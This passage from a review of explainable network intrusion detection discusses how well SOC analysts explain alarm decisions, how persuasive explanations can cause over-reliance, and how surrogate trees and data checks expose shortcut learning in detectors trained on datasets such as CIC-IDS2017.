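The scanner's record holds what an analyst needs to review the block, but a busy analyst might still make the wrong decision or be unable to defend it later. Researchers have often asked analysts what they think of explanations, but have rarely measured whether explanations help with either task. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) reviewed 257 documents for *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* and found only one peer-reviewed study, with four participants, that had asked working analysts both to judge alarms and to give their reasons.

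### Right decisions with wrong reasons

Moosmann and colleagues then ran a larger study themselves. In April 2025, 12 full-time analysts at one SOC in German-speaking Europe judged six cases based on real alarms the SOC had received some weeks earlier. The analysts had 30 minutes in total and could use their normal tools, but couldn't use AI or talk to one another. For each case, they decided whether the alarm pointed to a real security problem and explained why in their own words. Three reviewers assessed the explanations, generally accepting one if it showed that the analyst understood the cause or if another analyst could have used it.

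The analysts made the right decision 60 times out of 72 (83%). They wrote explanations for 57 of those decisions, but only 22 of the explanations (39%) gave the true cause.

| Case | Cause | Right decisions, out of 12 | Right explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scheduled scan by the company's vulnerability scanner | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | Developer traffic that a firewall rule allowed | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | Infected machine trying to reach an attacker's server | 9 | 5 |
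| 4 | Windows checking its internet connection | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | Repeated packets on an unstable Wi-Fi connection | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | Malicious script on a user's machine | 10 | 4 |

The last column adds up to 23, one more than the total in the paper, but the difference hardly affects the result.

The 83% is less impressive than it sounds because four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who dismissed everything would have scored 67%. The correct answer to case 4 is also unclear. The paper classes it as a false alarm, but a footnote lists it as a true alarm because this machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts made 54 correct decisions, or 75%.

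Case 1 resembles the false alarms from the company's scanner in the running example. The scan produced 2,034 log entries and 15 alerts in four hours. All 12 analysts correctly dismissed it, and eight could say why. The organisation's asset database listed the source address as the scanner, and that one fact was enough to make the decision and explain it.

In case 2, outgoing connections from developers' machines set off four alerts. These were false alarms because the firewall had a rule specifically for this traffic. Eleven analysts dismissed them, but only one gave the right reason, "developer test". One reviewer found that answer too vague, while the reviewer who knew the SOC accepted it.

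Another analyst explained case 2 as "download Ubuntu", meaning someone was downloading an operating system. This SOC treats such downloads as real alarms because they can hide malicious activity, so the analyst made the right decision for a reason that supported the opposite one. A manager who checked only decisions wouldn't notice the mistake, and the same reasoning could later lead the analyst to dismiss a dangerous download.

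Some of the rejected explanations just repeated the detector's output. For the infected machine, one analyst gave the alert's name, "Suspected Botnet". For the malicious script, some wrote that the security software had recognised it as malicious, which is true of every alert the software raises. An analyst could copy a tree's path or a list of SHAP scores into a report in the same way, so a correct explanation doesn't prove that the analyst understood the block.

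Neither experience nor confidence seemed to predict who would explain well. One analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning, while another with a low opinion of their own SOC skills gave several good explanations. The three best performers came from different technical backgrounds, but all compared several log fields and checked them against the asset database. One of the three weakest finished in 18 minutes with high confidence and wrote of one case, "action was prevented, it is OK". Twelve people are too few to rule out that experience helps on average, but a SOC manager can't assume that a senior or confident analyst can defend a block.

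### How far one SOC's results go

The study shows that professional analysts can make mostly correct decisions without being able to explain them. It can't establish how common this is, and Moosmann and colleagues don't claim that it applies to other SOCs. They chose the six cases by hand and allowed about five minutes for each. They also didn't let participants consult colleagues, which 92% of them normally do when unsure. Some participants may also have known the cause but described it badly.

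None of the analysts received an automated explanation, so the study measured the problem that explanations are supposed to solve but didn't test whether they solve it. The participants' complaints do provide some evidence about what help would be useful. They often complained of missing information, but nearly everything they wanted was in the logs or the asset database, and they had trouble finding it in time.

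Analysts at another SOC had similar difficulties. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) asked five junior analysts to think aloud during 400 investigations. The analysts often relied on assumptions without considering all the relevant evidence. The team then built a tool around four kinds of information: whether the alert is relevant to the customer, which other alerts are connected to it, how the machine involved normally behaves, and what evidence there is of an attack. Four other analysts tested it in 36 investigations. When the alert came from a real attack, those using the tool found more of the relevant information in fewer steps.

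In earlier work by some of the same researchers, following this four-part process raised the odds of a correct decision by 167%. An analyst who is normally right 60% of the time would then be right about 80% of the time. The process helps analysts gather evidence about the traffic and the machine, but doesn't explain the detector's model.

### What analysts ask for

In an early study, *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov (2022) interviewed ten people from one SOC about different ways of presenting an alert. The interviewees saw a Suricata alert for a port scan and the signature that triggered it, which matched any source that sent more than 50 connection requests in a second. They then saw a similar alert from a neural network, first with no explanation and then with the three most important features according to LIME and SHAP.

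In the SHAP table, those features were a value in the IPv6 header, a packet lifetime of 254 and a TCP window of zero. An analyst couldn't tell from these that the source was scanning ports, whereas the signature described the behaviour directly. The interviewees found the signature alert detailed and easy to understand, though limited in what it could detect. They thought the neural network's alerts required more knowledge and didn't give them enough information to make a decision. They saw no speed advantage in either kind of alert.

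Several interviewees still found the scores useful. One said they drew attention to features "I never would have thought of checking". Such a feature could be a real discovery or a sign that the model had learned something irrelevant. Eriksson and Grov couldn't tell which from the interviews because they didn't measure whether anyone judged alerts more accurately.

The interviewees said that a good alert should lead to an action and make clear what triggered it. They also wanted to know where the sensor was, which machines were internal, what analysts had concluded about earlier alerts of the same type, and how often the signature or model had been right. Most of this information concerns the network and the detector's past performance, and neither a decision-tree path nor a SHAP score contains it.

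A much larger study, *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025), found similar preferences. The researchers surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 over three months. All had at least a year's experience, and they worked on four continents. Recruitment was through professional forums and personal contacts, so the sample probably includes too many well-connected analysts.

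The survey included pictures of dashboards with explanations, and some interviewees also judged explanations written by a language model. For a new alert, analysts generally wanted the main evidence and the next step before any feature scores. One said, "Diving into deep algorithm explanations slows me down." Analysts trusted an explanation more if it drew on their own organisation's history, such as a similar past incident. The most senior analysts, who investigate complex attacks and refine detection rules, wanted more detail about the model.

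The Oslo interviewees also wanted to understand the model in more depth than SHAP and LIME allowed. The two studies are compatible if analysts need a short reason when they review a single alert and more detail about the model when they decide how much to rely on it.

### Why acceptance is a poor measure

The abstract of *Too Much to Trust?* reports that participants were consistently willing to accept outputs whose explanations seemed relevant and supported by evidence, even when the predictions were less accurate. The study did not include an experiment that varied accuracy, so this finding describes attitudes. The clearest support is a remark by one analyst, who thought that extra information with 60% accuracy could still save time in about 60% of cases, and that analysts would learn from experience when it was wrong.

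Even if analysts accept more of a detector's decisions when they see explanations, their own decisions may not improve. Suppose a detector blocks 100 sources, 80 of them correctly, and an analyst reviews every block. The numbers below are invented.

| | Without explanations | With persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct blocks kept, out of 80 | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong blocks lifted, out of 20 | 10 | 2 |
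| Blocks accepted | 80 | 96 |
| Correct decisions by the analyst | 80 | 80 |

Acceptance rises from 80% to 96%, but the analyst is right exactly as often as before, and 18 innocent sources stay blocked instead of 10. This is over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when the evidence should lead a person to reject it. The change would look like a success in a survey that measured only trust or satisfaction.

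*HiFi-XAI* presents explanations as a way for analysts to feel confident in acting on alerts, but confidence, too, helps only if it is higher for correct alerts than for wrong ones. Rastogi and colleagues argue that trust should match the system's reliability. They draw a curve in which trust rises and then falls as the amount of detail increases, but they based it on scores that they assigned to statements in the interviews, so it is better read as a hypothesis. They also report that average triage time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes in a pilot, but don't say how many analysts took part.

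A better test would give analysts a mix of correct and wrong blocks, show explanations for a random half of each, and count the correct blocks they keep and the wrong ones they lift. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of wrong blocks lifted, researchers would need about 90 judgements of wrong blocks with explanations and 90 without. They would need more if each analyst judged several blocks, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The study of 12 analysts collected only 72 decisions in total.

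### A figure without a traceable study

*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* says that a 2021 paper by Mahbooba and others showed that rule-based explanations raised analysts' alert-validation rate from 61% to 94%. If that were true, it would be strong evidence for readable detectors.

The cited paper seems to describe different work. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) to Enhance Trust Management in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Mahbooba, Timilsina and colleagues (2021) extracted rules from a decision tree trained on the KDD benchmark and compared the tree's accuracy with that of other algorithms, according to the abstract. The abstract mentions no experiment with analysts and neither percentage. It may have left out the result, but a rise of 33 percentage points among working analysts would be a surprising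 omission. Because the figure is unconfirmed, and it isn't clear who the analysts were or what "validation" meant, operators shouldn't use it to justify buying or deploying a detector.

### Showing less information

A small experiment measured decisions, though it tested the choice of information more than the explanations themselves. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that selects the groups of features, such as packet counts or timing, that are most relevant to an alert. It learned by imitating simulated analysts, which were programs trained to request information and classify alerts.

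Thirteen people, twelve of whom had never used an intrusion detector, then classified alerts with the assistant's help. Each judged four alerts with all the features visible, four with only the features the assistant selected, and four with those features plus the option to add others.

| | All features | Assistant's selection | Selection, with option to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
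| Average time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |
| Average trust score | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

Participants were faster and more accurate when they saw only the selected information. SHAP explanations were available in every condition, so the improvement came from narrowing the information rather than adding an explanation. Participants reported slightly more trust when they saw everything, even though they made more mistakes, which is another sign that trust can rise while accuracy falls.

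The improvement amounts to 11 more correct answers out of 52, and seven of those came from one type of alert, a false positive on which the AI's prediction was uncertain. Each condition included one such alert among its four. All 13 participants misjudged it when they could see every feature, but seven got it right with the selection. This is encouraging for reviewing wrong blocks, since reviewers most need to disagree with the detector when it raises a false positive. But the result comes from very few alerts, and experienced analysts may already know which features to ignore.

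The option to add features seems to have removed the benefit, and nobody judged the false positive correctly in that condition. But participants always did that condition last, so they may have been tired. Some saw the two views as two versions of the assistant and didn't know which to believe when the views conflicted.

ContextBuddy's explanations were also designed to reduce over-reliance on AI. Singh and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on AI when it gave them a recommendation with reasons. Making people wait for the recommendation can reduce this, but may lead experienced analysts to ignore good advice. ContextBuddy therefore gave evidence for and against each possible type of traffic without recommending one. For the scanner, such a display would put the low completion rate and the 340 ports on one side and the low request rate on the other. The experiment didn't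 compare this format with an ordinary recommendation, so its results don't show how much the format helped.

### Turning a tree's decision into prose

Many analysts would rather read a paragraph than a list of thresholds. Ziems, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection*, used GPT-4, then a leading language model, to write such paragraphs. They trained a decision tree, at most four tests deep, on traffic from smart devices. For each decision, they gave GPT-4 the whole tree as text, descriptions of the features, the tests on the path to that decision with the measured values, and the decision itself. They asked it to explain the decision in simple terms. For comparison, a program wrote one standard sentence for each test on the path.

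Ten people, half with a background in machine learning and half in security, read explanations of ten decisions and took a quiz. For each question, they had to say whether the tree would still make the same decision if one feature changed. A question about the scanner could be "If this source had sent 900 requests per second, would the outcome have been the same?" The answer is yes, although the path would be different, so the correct answers have to come from running the altered values through the tree.

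Readers of GPT-4's explanations scored 17.3 out of 25 on average, compared with 12.4 for readers of the standard sentences. Someone answering yes or no at random would score about 12.5, so the standard sentences seem to have taught readers very little about how the tree would treat other traffic. Printing the path may therefore be a poor way to explain a decision, even for a tree with only four levels. The sample was small and the scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 5.6 and 6.5.

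The quiz measures useful understanding, since an operator who can answer such questions can also tell a blocked user what would have changed the decision. But as Ziems and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't measure whether the explanation is correct. An explanation can give the right threshold and still contain a false statement that no question covers. The explanations also got worse as the trees became deeper and the prompts longer. Newer models may handle long prompts better, but their explanations still need to be checked.

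The following two invented explanations of the scanner's block are equally easy to read:

- "The tree blocked this source because it completed fewer than 10% of its connection attempts and contacted more than 50 ports."
- "The tree blocked this source because it was quietly mapping the network, keeping its request rate low to avoid detection."

Only the first explanation is faithful. The tree has no information about the source's purpose, and the low request rate counted against a block. An experienced analyst might still prefer the second explanation because it fits a familiar account of how attackers behave.

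With a decision tree, software can catch much of this. It can fill in the measured values and thresholds instead of leaving them to the language model, and it can use the sufficiency check for trees to test whether the stated conditions are enough to determine the decision. Background knowledge is harder to verify. Readers of GPT-4's explanations valued it, and a sentence about why scanners reach many closed ports may help a junior analyst. But it explains why the rule might make sense, not what the tree computed, so the display should keep it separate from the reason for the block.

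### AI agents that judge alerts

More recent systems use language models to investigate alerts as well as explain them. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) describes an agent built for a university SOC where two of the researchers worked as entry-level analysts. When an alert arrives, the agent searches network logs, looks up the reputation of outside addresses, and identifies the internal machine and its owner. It then writes a report with a verdict, the evidence and a recommendation, and an analyst reviews the report.

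Two researchers investigated eight real alerts, each once by hand and once with the agent. They were faster with the agent on seven, and the paper reports an average time saving of about 40%. Much of that saving depended on which method came first. The agent took 56% less time when they had already investigated the alert by hand, but only 4% less when they used the agent first. First attempts averaged 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 minutes with the agent, although these were on different alerts. The people who did the timing had also built the tool, and they didn't compare the two methods' accuracy.

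One case shows that a well-documented report can support a wrong block. An alert was raised for a possible SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web request. The signature had matched the word "Reverse", which is also the name of a database function. In its report, the agent cited the signature and the outside address's poor reputation, called the traffic malicious, and recommended blocking the address and isolating the web server. The analyst then told the agent to look at the traffic itself. The request was for an image whose filename contained "Reverse(1)", and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

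The first report was right that the signature had matched and that the address had a poor reputation, but it failed because neither fact showed that the request contained an attack. An analyst who judged the report by its clarity, or by whether it cited evidence, would probably have approved the block. Someone caught the mistake because they knew that the content of the request would settle the question and asked for it. Moosmann and colleagues' results suggest that many analysts might not have asked for it under time pressure.

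Analysts may already be fairly cautious about leaving decisions to language models. Banstola and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 3,000 questions that SOC analysts asked language models over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted explanations, scripts and summaries, and seldom asked for a decision. Banstola and colleagues also cite AACT, a system that learns from analysts' past decisions which alerts are harmless. It reduced the workload in one SOC by more than 60%. AACT can learn from analysts who can't explain their decisions, but it may also learn their mistakes. Past decisions alone also don't provide a reason that could be used to defend a new one.

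The university's agent is instructed to recommend blocking the outside address whenever it concludes that the traffic is malicious. Its instructions don't cover how many people share the address or how long the block should last, so the analyst has to assess both.

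## Can a clear explanation rest on the wrong evidence?

The university agent cited a real signature match that turned out not to be evidence of an attack. A detector that learns from data can make this kind of mistake for whole classes of traffic. Its explanations can be faithful to the model, but they justify a block only if they also describe something connected with the attack. Studying the model alone cannot establish that connection.

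Tree-learning algorithms have no protection against this mistake. In the earlier training example, the best available test was on completed connections. Suppose the researchers had recorded all the benign sources on Monday and all the malicious ones on Tuesday. A test on the date would reduce the impurity to zero, so the algorithm would choose it and stop splitting. The date is a shortcut, meaning a feature that separates the classes in a dataset for reasons unrelated to the attack. The path and the irreducible reason would both be "later than Monday", which would describe the tree accurately, but the tree would block all traffic from Tuesday onwards.

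### How Trustee builds a surrogate tree

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, developed Trustee, the surrogate-tree tool mentioned earlier, to look for shortcuts and similar faults in published models. It trains the tree on the model's answers instead of the true labels, so that the tree copies the model's mistakes too. With the suggested settings, it works as follows:

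1. The model labels every example in its training data.
2. Trustee draws 30% of these examples at random and trains a tree on part of them. It tests the tree on the rest and adds the examples where the tree and the model disagree to the pool, so that later draws include more of the difficult cases. It does this 50 times.
3. It keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, measured for classifiers as the F1 score of the tree's answers against the model's.
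4. It prunes that tree to the ten branches that classify the most examples.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 ten times and returns the tree that agrees most often, on average, with the other nine.

The last step guards against a tree that depends too much on one random draw. Suppose tree A agrees with tree B on 98% of examples and with tree C on 96%, while B and C agree on 84%. Average agreement is 97% for A, 91% for B and 90% for C, so Trustee returns A. When Jacobs and colleagues ran the tool 50 times without this step, most of the trees agreed closely, but a few averaged only about 80% agreement.

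A stable tree can still be wrong, since all ten trees imitate the same model on the same data and can share an error. A person who knows the protocols also has to judge whether a test is a shortcut, because Trustee doesn't identify shortcuts itself.

### A VPN classifier that read misaligned bytes

One of the models was a neural network that distinguished VPN traffic, which travels through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. Its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. The network read the first 784 bytes of each recorded session. Trustee produced a tree with only three tests, on bytes 43, 47 and 49, and the tree matched all of the network's decisions on the test data.

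The tree's first test was whether byte 49 was at most 17, and Jacobs and colleagues had to examine the recordings to interpret it. All the ordinary traffic included Ethernet headers, but about 90% of the VPN traffic didn't, so byte 49 held different information in the two classes for reasons unrelated to VPN use. In most VPN samples, it was the protocol number, which is 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP. In the other samples, it was part of the hardware address of the machine that sent the traffic. Two of those machines happened to have a value below 17 there, and the tree corrected the resulting errors with another byte that was also unrelated to VPN use.

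Jacobs and colleagues then changed the three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble ordinary traffic. The tree would now have misclassified every VPN sample, but the network's scores didn't change.

| Bytes altered | Average recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

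The network had many other shortcuts in the headers. The researchers had to alter the first 128 bytes before its recall fell close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A surrogate tree can match a network on every recorded example without relying on the same evidence. Suppose each of 20 bytes perfectly separates the two classes, and the network decides by majority vote among them. A tree can then match the network by testing only one byte. Changing that byte reverses the tree's decision but not the network's, because the other 19 bytes outvote it. An operator who used the tree to tell a blocked user what to change would therefore give useless advice.

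Agreement on test data shows that two models behave alike on similar data, but doesn't prove that they are the same function. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that a program can test two trees for equivalence in polynomial time by checking their leaves, but that deciding whether a single tree is equivalent to a tree ensemble is NP-hard.

### A forest that missed 1,000 attacks

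Heartbleed is a flaw in encryption software that lets an attacker read a server's memory. The attacker sends a short "heartbeat" message but states a much greater length, and a vulnerable server fills its reply to the stated length with whatever is in memory. Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on the CIC-IDS2017 dataset, which includes this attack, and reproduced the excellent scores others had reported.

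The surrogate tree had 899 nodes, 450 of them leaves, which was too many to inspect. The version pruned to its three main branches first tested whether the largest packet from the server exceeded about 12,000 bytes, and labelled everything above that as Heartbleed. When the researchers removed this feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the attack almost as well. The recordings showed that these times were so long because the attacker had never closed the connection between heartbeat messages.

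The researchers then produced 1,000 new Heartbleed flows with the same tool, but closed each connection once the server had leaked data. This made the total time much shorter and left the largest packet about the same size, and the forest detected none of the new flows.

Here too, the surrogate seems to have left out something important. If the packets were still above 12,000 bytes, the surrogate's leading rule would have caught the new attacks, so the forest must have depended on other features as well. The rule made sense, because unusually large replies are a direct result of the attack. An expert could therefore have approved the rule and deployed a forest that failed.

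The forest had very few Heartbleed examples to learn from. The test split, a quarter of the data, contained as few as three Heartbleed flows, so the training split probably contained about ten. The researchers balanced the classes by repeating the rare examples, which did not make them more varied.

The same tree detected two password-guessing attacks by their destination ports, 21 and 22, which servers normally use for file transfer and remote login. An operator who turned those port checks into blocking rules could cut off the company's own administrators.

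### A detector that relied on time-to-live

The third model, nPrintML, had an F1 of 0.999 on CIC-IDS2017. It used 4,480 features, most of them single bits from the headers of a flow's first five packets. The top splits in Trustee's tree used bits of the time-to-live (TTL) field, which each router reduces by one so that lost packets don't circulate forever.

In the recording, benign traffic came from machines inside the network and attacks came from outside. Most of the attacks came from a Linux machine, which starts its packets with a TTL of 64, and the distributed denial-of-service attack came from Windows, which starts at 128. The following table shows the resulting TTL bits if the attackers' packets cross one router and the benign packets cross none.

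| Sender | TTL on arrival | In binary |
|---|---|---|
| Inside, Linux | 64 | 01000000 |
| Inside, Windows | 128 | 10000000 |
| Outside attacker, Linux | 63 | 00111111 |
| Outside attacker, Windows | 127 | 01111111 |

The third bit is 1 only for the outside machines, and the second bit differs between the two attackers. A detector could therefore use these two bits to identify the denial-of-service attack without any information about traffic volume.

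Jacobs and colleagues kept removing prominent fields, including the TTL, and retraining the model until only the optional part of the TCP header was left. The model still reached an F1 of 0.990. Because there were thousands of features and little variety in the recording, another bit nearly always happened to match the labels.

They also tested the original model on traffic from their university's network, using Suricata's alerts as labels. It recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows and 14% of the 1,366 port scans, and its average F1 was 0.282. The surrogate explained part of the failure. Most scans in the training data had only one packet, and the model had learned to treat a missing second packet as the sign of a scan. On the university network, most scans had a second packet.

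Sometimes the surrogate's reason is sound. For Kitsune, the detector in the SDNator experiment, a pruned tree with two tests on recent packet counts closely matched the anomaly scores for a Mirai infection. When the researchers spaced out the attack packets, the scores fell towards those of benign traffic, which confirmed that Kitsune relied on packet volume. High volume is a reasonable sign of a flood. But in the recording the infected devices also scanned at about six times the normal packet rate, so the result is little evidence of how Kitsune would handle an infection that spreads slowly.

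### Did readability find the faults?

The researchers could start with the three byte positions in a small tree when investigating a network with 784 inputs, and with the TTL bits when investigating nPrintML. In *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* (January 2025), Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues report applying Trustee to nine models from eight published papers, including those above. They judged none of the nine credible and traced every failure to how the training data was collected, generated, represented or used. They chose the papers informally and could include only work they could reproduce, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

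But the trees were useful only to people who could interpret them. The condition "byte 49 is at most 17" is easy to read, but an analyst can't judge it without knowing what byte 49 contains. Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Beyond Measurement Metrics* from their work with network experts, who had to relate the highlighted bytes to the protocols before they could make sense of the explanations. An analyst who accepts a plausible explanation without doing this may approve a detector that relies on a shortcut.

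Experts can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct rule because it looks strange. Willinger and colleagues hope that surrogate trees will sometimes teach experts a legitimate strategy they didn't know. Experts can only tell such a strategy from a shortcut by investigating it.

Some shortcuts are easier to find without a model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, criticise Trustee's approach because its results depend on the chosen model and explanation method. Their tool, BiasSeeker, searches the data directly. For each packet field, it calculates the adjusted mutual information with the class label:

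AMI = (*I* − E[*I*]) / (max(*H*<sub>field</sub>, *H*<sub>label</sub>) − E[*I*])

*I* measures how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label, E[*I*] is the value expected by chance, and each *H* is the initial uncertainty in the field or label. A score near 0 means no more association than chance would produce, and 1 means that the field and label determine each other. Wang and colleagues treat a field as a potential shortcut if it has a high score, has no causal or protocol-level link to the class (which an expert still has to judge), and behaves differently in other datasets or environments.

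BiasSeeker also examines one field at a time, so it can miss shortcuts that combine fields. Suppose two bits are each 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and traffic is malicious exactly when they differ. Neither bit alone helps predict the label, so each scores about 0, but a tree that tests both bits can classify all the traffic correctly. Engineers therefore have good reason to inspect both the data and the model.

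### Shortcuts in trees trained directly

Replacing a neural network with a decision tree doesn't remove the shortcuts from the data. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, trained four kinds of model on 3.6 million flows from smart devices. The benign traffic was recorded first, and the attacks were recorded one type at a time on later days. Roy and Minu compared models that used only traffic behaviour with models that also used timestamps.

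| Model | Macro-F1, behaviour only | Macro-F1, with timestamps |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Random forest | 92.6% | 97.4% |
| Neural network | 92.6% | 84.1% |
| Linear model | 90.6% | 90.6% |

The trees benefited most because they can isolate a period with two tests, one for its start and one for its end, and then apply other tests within it. A linear model gives time a single weight, which can't pick out several separate periods. The sequence of simple thresholds that makes trees readable therefore also suits them to this shortcut. In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker secretly relays other machines' traffic. Timestamps raised the boosted trees' recall for this attack from 36% to 99.5% without making the attack itself any easier to recognise.

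A detector could also use addresses as a shortcut in the same dataset. Apart from the man-in-the-middle traffic, 99.5% of the attack flows came from one machine. A rule that blocked that machine's address would be short, faithful and almost perfectly accurate on the recorded traffic, but useless on any other network.

Even a rule about the traffic itself can be a shortcut. Yan, Lang and Li (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection*, found that the packet lengths 60, 182 and 60, in that order, identify botnet traffic in CIC-IDS2017 with 88.6% recall and 93.3% precision. The rule is easy to understand, but one lost packet can break the sequence. They also tested LUCID, a neural detector whose inputs include relative times, TCP window sizes and the list of protocols in each packet. Its F1 fell from 94.9% to below 50% when they altered or removed those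 features. In one dataset, the protocol list separated the classes only because the malicious traffic was captured in a different format.

### Defects in CIC-IDS2017

CIC-IDS2017 has errors as well as shortcuts, which matters for IDSForge and DeepWeave because both were evaluated on it. According to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), users have reported duplicated features and packets, wrongly constructed flows, inconsistent timestamps and labelling problems. Researchers have repaired or rewritten the software that computed the flows and released improved versions.

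A corrected dataset may still need cleaning. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) started from a corrected release, then removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. That left only 7,695 port-scan flows, compared with more than 1.4 million benign ones. The paper also excluded Heartbleed from its experiments.

The thresholds also depend on the software that measures the flows. Some flows in the original dataset last more than 100 seconds, but in *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), a different tool split flows at 60 seconds. If a tree learned to block flows longer than 90 seconds, that rule would never match on a network that split flows at 60. The printed rule would look the same, so the operator might not notice the failure. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) found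 that even the repaired software lacks the standard time limit for active flows.

The evidence on how much these defects affect scores is mixed. The 2024 comparison of measuring tools found no drastic change for CIC-IDS2017, and its models still did very well on the recomputed flows. Earlier work cited in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* found that the errors changed reported performance substantially. A high score on a repaired version doesn't rule out shortcuts such as TTL, since recomputing the flows doesn't change where the attacks came from.

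### When the traffic changes

A threshold can be valid when an engineer approves it and later become a poor reason to block traffic. Suppose the limit of 200 requests per second in the example tree was sensible because the busiest ordinary client sent 80. A year later, the company introduces an application that sends 250 requests per second when it reconnects after an outage. Most of those attempts fail while the server restarts, so the application meets both flooding conditions and the tree blocks it. The explanation is still faithful to the tree, but a high rate with few completed connections no longer distinguishes a flood from a client reconnecting after an outage.

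Attackers change too, and the Heartbleed experiment shows that they may need to do very little. Yan and colleagues add that the same flow can look different on another network because packets arrive out of order, get lost or appear twice.

An operator can watch for this by recording the share of confirmed benign traffic that crosses each threshold. If 0.01% of ordinary clients exceeded 200 requests per second at first and 2% do now, someone needs to review the rule before it causes more wrong blocks. A change in the measuring software should prompt the same review.

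### Three checks before a condition blocks traffic

An engineer can check whether the current model uses a feature by masking it without retraining. Cherepanov and colleagues trained a neural network, without internet addresses, to recognise applications in the same VPN dataset. Its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 50.2% when they masked the ports and the TCP sequence and acknowledgement numbers.

Retraining without the feature shows whether the remaining ones can replace it. The same network recovered to 91.1%, which might mean that it had learned something real about the applications or just more shortcuts. The VPN classifier and nPrintML also kept their scores after losing their most prominent features, so even when the score doesn't change, the engineer has to inspect whatever replaced the feature.

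Testing on another network is a stronger check than randomly splitting one recording, because a random split can put packets from the same flow in both the training and test data. Those packets share ports and have related sequence numbers, so a model can recognise the flow instead of the kind of traffic. In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) re-examined models with reported accuracy of up to 98% on encrypted traffic. When they kept all the packets of each flow on one side of the split, accuracy barely reached 40%.

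Roy and Minu recommend holding out whole recordings, which is stricter than splitting flows at random. In their experiments, random splitting raised the share of attacks detected by up to 14 percentage points. But holding out whole recordings did not prevent timestamps from raising the boosted trees' score to 99.3%, because all the recordings of one attack came from the same period. Roy and Minu therefore also advise removing timestamps and host addresses, repeating the test with several random splits and kinds of model, and reporting recall for each attack separately.

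A different network changes the routers, machines and habits at once. If one isn't available, the engineer can regenerate the attack with one realistic change, as Jacobs and colleagues did by closing the connection. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) turns this into a cycle: train a model, explain it, collect new data that removes the fault, and train again.

An analyst can check whether the condition makes sense for the protocol by asking whether an attacker could avoid it and still succeed, and whether harmless traffic could meet it.

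| Condition | Could the attack succeed without it? | Could harmless traffic meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| TTL shows that the packet crossed a router | Yes, from a machine inside the network | Yes, from any outside visitor |
| Very large reply from the server (Heartbleed) | Yes, if the attacker asks for less memory at a time | Possibly, during a large transfer |
| More than 50 ports contacted (scan) | Only with a smaller scan or one spread over time or several addresses | Yes, from a monitoring service |

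The TTL condition does not justify a block. The large reply is related to Heartbleed, but the attacker chooses its size, so it would be better to check whether the heartbeat message's stated length exceeds its actual length. The port count is the strongest of the three conditions because a broad scan consists of contacting many ports, but it still needs the exemption for monitoring services.
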